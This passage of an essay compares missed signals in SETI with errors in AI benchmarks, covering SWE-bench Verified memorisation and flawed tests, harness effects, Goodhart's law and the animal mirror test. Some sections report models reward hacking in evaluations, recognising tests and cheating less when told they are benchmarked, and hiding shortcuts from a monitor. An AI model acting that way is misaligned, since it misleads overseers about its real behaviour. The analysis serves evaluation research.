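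A single score can hide both errors. Suppose the automatic tests in a coding benchmark accept only 85% of correct solutions. A model that can solve 90% of the tasks scores 76.5%. A weaker model that can solve only 70% would score 59.5%, but if it has memorised the published answers to another 17% of the tasks, it also scores 76.5%.

Unlike astronomers, evaluators can look for their misses, by taking an answer that failed and checking whether it was right.

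### Construct validity

Psychologists call a theoretical quantity that they want to measure but cannot observe, such as personality, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct the test is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to AI and traces its original form to a 1955 article by Cronbach and Meehl. Different tests of the same construct should agree with each other (*convergent validity*) and agree less with tests of something else (*discriminant validity*). For example, if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others. But such agreement does not prove that the benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, since the same models might have seen the answers to all of them.

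Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed how well AI benchmarks meet this standard in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). They narrowed 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences up to 2024 down to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Then 29 experts reviewed those articles.

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
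| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Among the articles that gave a definition, 47.8% defined something whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. So only about 41% of all benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of what they measured. The 53.4% is probably generous, because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured what users want. These figures also depend on judgement. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether an article uses statistics should be easier to judge, and it is worrying that only 16% did, because a lead of a few points on a small benchmark may be luck.

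A benchmark can also measure only part of a construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Injection tests in SETI have the same weakness when every injected signal is a straight tone.

### Both errors in one benchmark

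SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, produced both kinds of error. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a fix. The fix must then pass two sets of automated tests that the model has not seen, one to check that the problem is gone and the other to check that everything else still works.

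OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems. It abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

The first is false credit. The projects are public and many developers train their models on public code, so a model's training data may include the human-written fix. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task, with up to 15 turns to elicit memorized details. Each reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

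This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 without having seen the answers, but a rise that small could easily have come from memorization.

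The second reason is misses. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%):

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded particular details of implementation, and so rejected many solutions that worked.
- In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description had not mentioned.
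- The other 7 had various other faults.

In one task from the second group, the original programmer had fixed three separate problems at once. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the problem described and still failed.

The 59.4% rate of flawed tasks does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing, and flawed tests are a common reason for failure. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%, and a model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for a model to show improvement.

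Some flawed tests reject able programmers and accept models that remember the original fix. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A programmer who had never seen the fix could solve the problem but fail the tests by choosing another name, whereas a model that remembered the fix could supply the right one. In another task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 used it after recalling in its written reasoning that it had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. Because of tests like these, as the best models ran out of sound tasks to solve, higher scores increasingly reflected what the models had seen in training.

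OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder cases of memorised answers. Leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited the benchmark for similar flaws.

A model can also get false credit by reward hacking, even on a task it has never seen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

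### When the answer key is wrong

The human solutions used for marking can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are hard to guess and, as far as the researchers knew, had not been published, so a model is less likely to get credit for guessing them or looking them up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and no human hints, answered 49 of the 50 correctly at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

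Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, so it seemed to have done worse. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the specialists' corrected solution.

Errors in an answer key become easier to notice as models improve. If a key has three errors in 50 problems, a model that gets 60% of the problems right will disagree with the key on about 22 problems and be right on fewer than two of them, so nobody will have much reason to check the key. A model that gets 98% right will disagree with the key on about four problems and be right on about three of them.

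Checking only the disagreements also misses mistakes that an agent and a specialist share, so the agent gets credit for a wrong answer. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely.

Astra's one remaining failure is hard to interpret. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, and no agent solved it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt", so the agents may have been unable to do the mathematics or may have taken the question too literally. Other failures had little to do with physics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced no valid answer to one problem because it kept reaching its output limit, although it solved the same problem in a separate run without web access. GLM 5.3 did worse with web access (21 correct) than without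 it (26), largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition, so a second run could give somewhat different scores.

They take the 98% as evidence only that Astra can carry out well-defined calculations, which they think some models may already do better than the best human researchers. Physicists also have to build theories and choose which questions are worth asking, and the problems did not test either skill. When the paper appeared in October 2026, AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

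### One model, two scores

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple interactive games whose goals players must work out. According to ARC Prize (2026), the organisation that runs it, the games reward learning on the fly, efficient exploration, and the ability to set one's own goals. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

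Developers call this surrounding software a *harness*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. An earlier version of the model had already scored 62.7% and 99.9% with them in September. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work.

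The 70.3% score therefore measures how well GPT-6.2 Astra plays through a minimal interface that is the same for every model, while the 100% score measures how well it plays with memory software designed for it. In September the adapted set-up cost $19,000 to run and the standard one cost $26,000, so the better result did not simply come from more computing.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had argued about this in August, when an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official set-up. The Decoder reported that the model had lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires a standard set-up without any company's special settings.

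The two sides are right about different questions. The 100% score is the better guide to whether an AI system can learn these games, because one set-up that works is enough to show that it can. For that question, the environments that the model failed only in the standard set-up are missed detections. The case for the standard score is stronger when choosing between models from different companies, although the same interface may handicap one model more than another. The adapted set-up is better for comparing models with people, because human players keep their memory between moves.

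Software has made this kind of difference in astronomy too, where averaging the data hid most of Margot's injected tones. A low benchmark score, like a null result from a telescope, is evidence against only what the set-up could have detected. It is unclear how much the models and the software around them each contributed to the "under 1%" in March.

### Benchmarks as messages to aliens

The software engineers' descriptions and the physicists' prompts sometimes left out information a solver needed. In *What Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence Can Teach Us About ASI Benchmarks*, Jumyung Park (2026) argues that this is a general problem with benchmarks and compares it with attempts to contact extraterrestrials. The essay is about tests for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, and reports no experiments.

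In Park's comparison, the设计er of a benchmark is the sender, the benchmark is the message, and the model is the alien. If the alien doesn't respond as the sender hoped, it may lack intelligence or may have misunderstood the message, and the sender cannot tell which. Park's example of careful design is the Voyager Golden Record, a disc that NASA sent out of the solar system with engraved instructions for playing it. According to Park, its designers avoided arrows in their diagrams. The meaning of an arrow depends on experience of things that move and point in a direction, even though it looks universal to people.

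Park applies this to ARC-AGI-3 and its two predecessors. Their designers tried to rely only on "core knowledge", a small stock of basic concepts. Park objects that nobody has listed these concepts fully or shown that they are enough to solve the tasks. If people find a task easy, they must be drawing on human experience, so no such task can be free of human assumptions. Park thinks ARC-AGI-3 may depend on these assumptions even more than the earlier two because it has a user interface, and suggests testing this by comparing people who grew up with computers to people who have rarely used one.

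Park proposes that designers state their assumptions, argue that these are sufficient, and supply them with the benchmark. Designers could also test a benchmark on several very different solvers, such as agents that do not use vision. If only one narrow type of solver succeeds, Park would take that as a sign of hidden assumptions.

The essay's central point is sound but lacks evidence, which the audit of SWE-bench Verified provides. One task description left out the name `get_annotation`, which its writers knew, so a model that fixed the bug but did not guess the name failed for a reason unrelated to its ability.

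But unlike someone sending a message to the stars, evaluators can rephrase the question, give a hint, read the model's reasoning, or ask an engineer whether a rejected solution works, all within a day. A score alone is ambiguous in the way Park describes, but investigating the failures can often resolve the ambiguity. Current language models also differ from aliens because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Park partly accepts this, and suggests that they came to dominate the earlier ARC benchmarks because they were best at picking up human abstractions. If so, the benchmarks' hidden assumptions may have led evaluators to wrongly credit models with general intelligence, as well as to miss intelligence.

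Limited memory is another cause of failure on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differed by 29.7 points because it could remember more in one set-up than in the other. The human assumptions built into the games cannot explain the difference, since both set-ups used the same kind of games with the same assumptions.

Park's remedies also have problems. A written list of assumptions is another message, and the reader needs further assumptions to understand it. A designer can make the list longer but can hardly prove that it is complete. The trial with different solvers is ambiguous in the same way as the benchmark. If only one type of system passes a physics test, the test may favour that type unfairly, or the others may be unable to do physics. Park's comparison of people with and without computer experience is more promising, because researchers already know that both groups are intelligent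 and could attribute most of any gap between their results to the interface.

### Models that suspect a test

A radio signal leaves its source long before anyone points a telescope at it, so observing the signal cannot change it, but an AI model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as a system's ability to recognise when it is being tested.

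AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports on models that the UK institute tested before release. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that in 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

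A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may not act on that belief. Anthropic's own measure is stricter because it requires signs that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. According to cheema, Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts when it examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during an audit of its behaviour, and in 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

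Even so, the 96% weakens any inference from the test. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs. An evaluator using astronomers' formula for null results could say with 95% confidence that the model would do something harmful in fewer than 0.3% of similar runs. But suppose it suspected a test in 960 of the runs, and suspicion changes its behaviour. Only the other 40 runs are then direct evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing, and the limit rises to about 7%. This is the worst case, because all 1,000 runs would be informative if suspicion did not change the model's behaviour. More runs would not remove the problem if users' requests rarely arouse the same suspicion.

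There is some evidence that a model can look better than it is when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison, and calls the results very tentative.

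In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. They found the opposite gap, with all six models doing worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its performance in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the purpose, so these models may have been responding to what they mistakenly thought was being tested.

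These results may be compatible. In the extra line, peralice told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, which revealed something about its purpose as well as that it was a test. If a model's guess about the purpose affects its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested, an evaluator cannot correct for that suspicion by simply assuming that the model would behave worse in real use. It could behave better or worse there, depending on what it thinks the evaluator wants to see in the test.

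## Whether a missed signal is a case of Goodhart's law

SETI's reliance on narrow tones can look like an obvious case of Goodhart's law. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. A detection criterion is a proxy for intelligence.
2. Astronomers build their searches to do well on the criterion.
3. A proxy under that kind of pressure comes apart from its target.
4. Searches will therefore miss intelligence.

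The conclusion is probably true if there is any intelligence within range to miss, but the reason could be unrelated to Goodhart's law.

### The premises

Searchers themselves state the first premise, that their criteria are proxies. Gerrard and Sheikh write that their criteria point to a technological and distant source, "as a proxy for intelligent and extra-terrestrial origin". The premise holds even when the signal itself is the target. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Wright, 2021) separates searches for communications from searches for artefacts. Wright writes that in a search for communications the signal is the target and the transmitter is incidental. This could be read as an objection to the premise, but someone who only wants to find a message still has to recognise it by something measurable, such as its width.

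The second premise is ambiguous. Astronomers design receivers and software to find any narrow tones, but they do not try to collect as many matches as possible, the way a call centre might try to collect short calls. Gerrard and Sheikh's software found almost 169 million narrow, drifting hits, and most of the later steps are meant to remove them.

Those later steps do select on the proxy, since they keep the hits that look most like a distant transmitter, but the error this produces is a false alarm. Someone who picks the most signal-like of 169 million hits will mostly pick interference that happens to look right, just as a company that hires the top scorer on a test is partly selecting for luck. In all four of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms, the trouble comes from things that score high on the proxy and turn out to be worth less than expected, whereas a missed civilisation is valuable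 but scores low. BLC1, the tone from the direction of Proxima Centauri that turned out to be interference, is therefore a better example of Goodhart's law than a missed signal would be.

The main objection is to the third premise. Hanoi's reward for rat tails led people to farm rats, but observing a star does not change it, and most senders have had no time to react to our search. Light that left Earth during Project Ozma in 1960 has now travelled 66 light-years, so a reply could have reached us only from within 33 light-years. Any signal now arriving from farther away left before its sender could have known that anyone on Earth was searching.

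A search for narrow tones would have missed a civilisation that uses only wideband transmitters in 1960, and will miss it today. The criterion had this coverage gap from the start and has not got worse. John and colleagues would class the gap as an open proxy failure, one not caused by optimisation. Singam, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of investigational paradigms for the discovery of noncanonical astrophysical phenomena*, trace such gaps to how studies are usually designed. Researchers have to specify what they are looking for before they build an instrument, and because they know of only one inhabited planet, most have specified things that exist on Earth or might exist in its future.

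### What Neth's model requires

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that every proxy leaves something out, but that this alone is no reason to avoid using one, because the true value may be too complicated to measure. Neth therefore reserves the term "proxy failure" for cases in which *maximising* the proxy leads to bad outcomes.

The model, which Neth takes from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, describes the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. The proxy counts only some of them. Every feature requires resources, which are limited. Under these assumptions, if maximising the proxy leads to a final state, every uncounted feature will be at its lowest level there. Otherwise, somebody could reduce an uncounted feature a little and use the freed resources to increase a counted one, which would raise the proxy further.

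Whether this does any harm depends on how much the uncounted features matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition for harm that Neth rejects, partly because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth suggests two others:

- *Minimal Balance*: in the best possible state, at least one uncounted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one uncounted feature is above its minimum now, and any state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one.

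If only Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy will fall short of the best outcome but may still improve on the present. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy will be worse than doing nothing.

In this model, optimisation changes the state of the world. If "the world" means the sky, the model does not apply to missed signals, because looking for narrowband transmissions does not reduce a civilisation's wideband ones. But the theorem could apply to how astronomers use their telescope time, which they can change.

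Suppose an observatory has 100 hours to divide between narrowband searching, *n*, and wideband searching, *w*. Extra hours of either kind bring diminishing returns, and narrow signals seem the better bet, so that the true value of the programme is

3√*n* + √*w*

A funder who counts only narrowband hours will push the observatory towards the last row of this table.

| Narrowband hours | Wideband hours | True value |
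|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 28.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 31.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 31.6 (the best possible) |
| 100 | 0 | 30.0 |

Minimal Balance holds here, since the best programme includes some wideband searching. Following the funder's rule will make an observatory's programme worse if it began with 80 and 20 hours, but better if it began with 50 and 50. The resulting programme falls only about 5% short of the best one, though the shortfall would be 29% if the two kinds of search were equally promising. Real pressure on searchers can therefore do little damage, or even some good, depending on what they were doing before and how good the neglected searches were.

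### How much pressure acts on searchers

The best reply to the objection is that the people who search the sky respond to the criterion, even though the sky doesn't. They might respond by changing their instruments, software, detector training data, or funding applications.

Software provides the most direct evidence. Gerrard and Sheikh changed the list of frequencies that their pipeline ignores several times during the survey, after inspecting its output. Early sessions reached the cap of 1,000 plots more often, and the team expects the number of plots per session to keep falling. A falling number is a reasonable proxy for a better filter, but a team could also lower it by ignoring more of the band. Gerrard and Sheikh have a good reason not to ignore too much, because they want to find something. Still, they can't tell from the number of plots whether their latest change also removed a real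 signal.

Learned detectors seem to fit the reply even better, because training is optimisation. The network that Imran tested missed pulsed tones, but an untrained network would not have found them either, so there is no evidence that training made this gap worse. The network also classified interference by its appearance, which produced false alarms, and this fault does resemble Goodhart's law.

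Instruments have mostly changed in the opposite direction, as receivers have come to cover a much wider range of frequencies.

Wright blames the field's past narrowness mainly on "insufficient and narrow funding, not a lack of imagination or scientific rigor". Researchers had proposed many more technosignatures than anyone had looked for, but from the 1980s to the 2000s the projects that could get funding were radio and laser searches. Sheikh (2019), in *Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches*, offers nine criteria for comparing kinds of search, because the variety of proposals makes a balanced strategy hard to develop, "especially from a funding perspective". Wright classes four of the nine as purely practical: cost, observing capability, sensitivity and side benefits for other research. In NASA's version of the list, searches that reuse data from other astronomical surveys do best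 on cost, timeliness and side benefits.

A funder who looked only at the practical criteria would favour convenient searches over promising ones. The other five criteria counter this because they concern the technology itself, such as how long it would last and how easily astronomers could mistake it for something natural. Wright's history gives the reply less support than it first seems to. A shortage of money explains why astronomers did not look more widely, but it doesn't show that success with narrow tones drew them away from other searches. In the 2010s the field broadened, and NASA began to support it again, especially in directions other than radio and lasers. Growing pressure to do well on the narrowband criterion should have narrowed the field instead.

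The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the reply, that money and convenience influence which gaps stay open. It does not show that searches have become worse at finding intelligence as they have become better at finding tones. Showing that would require running old and new versions of a pipeline on the same wide range of injected signals, and finding that the newer versions recover fewer of the signal shapes they weren't designed to find.

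### The drunkard's search

The joke about the drunkard and the street lamp describes the effect of funding better than Goodhart's law does. The joke came up at the first international SETI conference, in Soviet Armenia in 1971. According to the chemist Leslie Orgel's summary, which Haqq-Misra quotes, Francis Crick said that you can only look where the light is, and Carl Sagan replied that there were alternative strategies.

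Kaplan partly defended the drunkard for starting his search in the light, because a guess may be easier to refute there. Kaplan added that looking there may eliminate more possibilities or make the next step clearer.

An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this defence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the key is under the lamp and a 90% chance that it is in the dark. Ten minutes of searching in the right place will find the key 90% of the time under the lamp, but only 5% of the time in the dark. The drunkard's chance of success is 9% under the lamp and 4.5% in the dark, so he should start under the lamp. If he finds nothing in those ten minutes, the chance that the key is there falls to about 1%, and he should move on.

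Kaplan's defence therefore justifies starting where searching is easiest, but not staying there indefinitely. Astronomers can reasonably reply that they have hardly begun. Haqq-Misra cites an estimate that radio searches have covered about the same fraction of the possible range of signals as a small swimming pool is of the Earth's oceans.

Haqq-Misra turns the joke into a grid based on two questions. A technosignature is *accessible* if it lies within the region that astronomers can search today, which includes the solar system and all known planets, stars and galaxies. It is *recognisable* if they could detect it with existing tools.

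| | Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognisable** | *Explore*: keep looking with present methods, for example for radio signals | *Expand*: find new targets, such as planets that nobody has discovered yet |
| **Unrecognisable** | *Evolve*: develop new theories and instruments, for technology unlike anything on Earth | *Exist*: wait, and hope for luck |

Astronomers, unlike the drunkard looking for his key, don't know whether there is anything to find. Haqq-Misra therefore thinks their choice among the four strategies depends on the odds they give each possibility beforehand.

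The grid separates signals that are out of reach from signals that astronomers could observe but overlook, but it treats faint signals inconsistently. Haqq-Misra counts the undetectable belt of satellites around TRAPPIST-1 e as unrecognisable, which puts it in the same box as technology too strange for anyone to notice. Yet he lists the Square Kilometre Array, a more sensitive radio telescope now being built, under "Expand". More sensitivity could reveal a faint signal but would not help anyone recognise a strange one.

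Looking where it is easiest can be a bad strategy, but the search doesn't move the keys or anything else in the grid. The drunkard would be a case of Goodhart's law if someone paid him for each square metre he searched and he began to choose the smoothest pavement. Haqq-Misra touches on this possibility at the end of his paper, writing that scientists should keep looking even if all a scientist can do "or is paid to do" is search under the light.

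### Hard cases

A search can also miss something because the observed party adapts to it. To distinguish this from a coverage gap or an easy search, it helps to ask what the criterion changed and whether that change weakened the link between proxy and target.

| Case | What changes because of the criterion | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma around a star widens a tone until a narrowband search misses it | Nothing | Coverage gap |
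| A team plans its survey to raise its figure of merit | The survey | Goodhart's law, if the survey gets worse |
| A model in training stops mentioning its shortcuts because a monitor penalises them | The model's written reasoning | Goodhart's law |
| A civilisation hides from everyone | Nothing | Coverage gap |
| A civilisation learns what astronomers look for and avoids sending it | The civilisation's signals | Goodhart's law |
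| A civilisation builds a beacon to suit astronomers | The civilisation's signals | Adaptation that improves the proxy |

The plasma would have widened the tone even if the sender had transmitted exactly what astronomers hoped for, so missing it is a coverage gap. The score-driven survey is still hypothetical. The model trained against its monitor is the clearest example of Goodhart's law in the table, and Google's small training run shows that this can happen.

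A hidden civilisation is an example of Goodhart's law if it hides in response to what it knows or guesses about how astronomers search. If it spread its signals across many frequencies because it knew that astronomers look for narrow tones, it would be defeating that criterion. General radio silence doesn't count, because a civilisation that keeps it as a precaution would do so even if Earth had no telescopes. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversaries usually try to raise a proxy, while this one would be trying to lower it, but both deliberately break the link between the proxy and what it is meant to measure. Only civilisations within 33 light-years could have reacted to an actual search, though others could have guessed what a search would look for.

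The builder of a beacon also has to guess, and Gerrard and Sheikh's imagined sender has to allow for the time the signal will take to arrive. But the sender wants the proxy to work, unlike Hanoi's rat farmers.

A proxy can also get worse over time for reasons unrelated to its use, and Neth concedes that his model leaves out such causes. If other civilisations have moved towards weak wideband transmitters, as Earth's has, narrow tones are a worse proxy for them than they used to be, but searching for those tones did not cause the change.

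### The mirror test

SETI has not yet discovered a signal it missed, but animal researchers believe their tests have missed some signs of intelligence. In 1970 Gordon Gallup introduced a test of whether an animal recognises itself. An experimenter puts a mark on a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it looks in the mirror and then touches the mark. Touching the mark is a proxy for self-recognition, which is a proxy for self-awareness.

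Two Asian elephants failed an early version of the mirror test, with a fairly small mirror well out of reach of their trunks. *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss, 2006) describes a second attempt at the Bronx Zoo, with a mirror 2.44 metres square that three elephants could touch. All three used it to examine themselves, for example by putting their trunks in their mouths in front of it. One, Happy, also passed the mark test. She touched her head on or near a visible mark 12 times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, and never near an invisible mark on the other side.

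Happy ignored the mark in later trials, and the other two elephants never touched theirs. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that paint may seem trivial to an animal that covers itself in mud and dust. Gallup called the evidence "compelling" at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *But do they all think they’re fat?* But in 2020 *Self-Recognition in Animals*, by Gallup and Anderson, accepted self-recognition only in humans and some great apes. Whether the early failure was a missed signal therefore depends on how strong the evidence is from one elephant's success on one day.

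The results for the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, are much more consistent. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) injected a brown mark resembling a parasite under the skin of each fish's throat. All 14 fish scraped their throats when they had a mirror, and none did without one. Six of the 14 also received blue and green marks, and none scraped at those. Including the four fish from an earlier study, 17 of 18 have passed, compared with roughly 40% of chimpanzees. If the researchers had started with blue marks, they would have recorded that the species always fails the mirror test.

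Critics doubt that the fish recognise themselves. In *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, Gallup told Hakai Magazine that wrasses have a "hardwired preoccupation" with such marks, and that the fish may have been signalling to what they took for another fish. The original study, *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, had tried to rule out a simple reflex. A wrasse normally removes a parasite by biting it, so a fish acting on instinct should have bitten the mirror.

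In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, De Waal (2019) raised a different problem with injected marks, which may hurt or itch. Rhesus monkeys fail the test with paint, but monkeys with surgical head implants used a mirror to groom around the implants. De Waal concluded that the fish were closer to monkeys than to apes. He also proposed that self-awareness has a series of levels, rejecting the idea that animals either have it or lack it.

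*On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reports a later experiment that answers much of this. Unmarked fish scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a brown mark painted on it. They did not do so after seeing a photograph of a stranger, or if they had never used a mirror. An itch cannot explain this, and a reflex set off by any parasite-like spot should have occurred with the stranger's picture too. Kohda and colleagues infer that the fish have a mental image of their own faces, which is still far less than the reflective self-awareness people usually have in mind. The dispute continues, and *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) includes the wrasse among the species that pass only "to some extent".

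The early elephant test had a coverage gap because the mirror was in the wrong place. Nobody had trained the elephants or tuned the test. The mirror test has also produced a result much closer to Goodhart's law. Researchers gave rhesus monkeys food rewards over thousands of trials until the monkeys touched marks on their faces in front of a mirror. De Waal finds this about as meaningful as teaching a monkey to type a line of Shakespeare. The training directly raised performance on the proxy, so the result was a doubtful pass rather than a missed signal.

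Adapting a test to a species carries a similar risk, because an experimenter who keeps changing the mark until an animal responds is also selecting on the proxy. The wrasse researchers avoided this by using brown marks from the start and trying other colours afterwards. Even a suitable mark does not guarantee a pass, since marmosets failed with a dot of chocolate cream, a food they love, and tried to eat it off the mirror. Neth defends a comparable practice in AI, where sceptics who revise a test of intelligence after a machine passes it are accused of moving the goalposts. He argues that if the test was only ever a proxy, it is often reasonable to revise it once its faults become clear.

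People can fail the mirror test too. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites a study in which only two of 82 children in rural Kenya passed, perhaps because of cultural differences or less experience with mirrors. This doesn't mean the other 80 had no sense of self, because there is plenty of other evidence that children have one. Astronomers who find no narrow tone from a star have no other evidence to check the result against.

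## Choosing criteria that miss less

A narrowband search misses wideband signals however carefully astronomers run it, so they have proposed also looking for anything unusual, for faint wideband leakage, and for signals that contrast with their natural surroundings. Each of these criteria admits false alarms that a narrowband search would exclude. AI developers more often face a proxy that becomes less reliable as they optimize for it, and they use different remedies.

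### Looking for anything unusual

Most searches start from a model of what alien technology would look like. Wright points out that this requires guessing how and why somebody built it. In 2000 Djorgovski proposed an alternative, "generalized SETI", which searches astronomical catalogues for objects that stand out in any way. Wright defends the idea, arguing that any convincing sign of technology must differ from every plausible natural source. A sensitive enough search for outliers should then find it without anyone describing it first. This would close much of the coverage gap, but only for signals that are unusual in some property that a catalogue records. The search would still miss a message that looked like the glow of a warm object.

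It is also hard to learn anything from an anomaly search that finds nothing. A search for Dyson spheres, by contrast, can set limits even if it finds none. These hypothetical structures would surround a star to collect its energy, and they would glow in the infrared. Astronomers can rank stars by how much extra infrared light they give off, and the top star sets a first upper limit on the glow of any Dyson sphere in the sample. If that star turns out to be merely dusty, the limit drops to the next star's excess. Anomalies can't be ranked this way, because one star may have a strange colour and another a strange motion. Wright acknowledges that the "strength" of a technosignature may be impossible to define in an anomaly search.

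An anomaly also need not be technological. Some people speculated that the interstellar object 'Oumuamua was artificial, but planetary scientists soon showed that it fitted their expectations for natural objects. Astronomers will find more such anomalies as they compare more properties. If they compare a million stars on 100 unrelated properties and flag every star in the most extreme 0.01% on any of them, they will flag about 10,000 stars even if all the stars are natural. Following up may still be worthwhile, since extreme natural objects are often interesting in themselves.

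Painter, Croft and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive*, applied a similar idea to radio data from 2,623 stars. They divided the spectrum into overlapping blocks 2,860 hertz wide and tested whether the power readings in each block looked like noise. Their measure was *kurtosis*:

kurtosis = (average of (reading − mean)⁴ ÷ standard deviation⁴) − 3

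Kurtosis is zero for noise that follows a bell curve, and it rises if a few readings are extreme. It uses the fourth power of each reading's distance from the mean, so one reading 10 standard deviations away adds as much as 10,000 readings that are one standard deviation away. Signals of many shapes can therefore raise it. Painter and colleagues kept a block if its kurtosis was at least 0.5 in most of the on-star pointings and no more than 0.25 in every off-star one.

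| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Strong readings in at least two of the three on-star pointings | 24,368,715 blocks |
| High kurtosis on the star and low kurtosis off it | 175,160 blocks |
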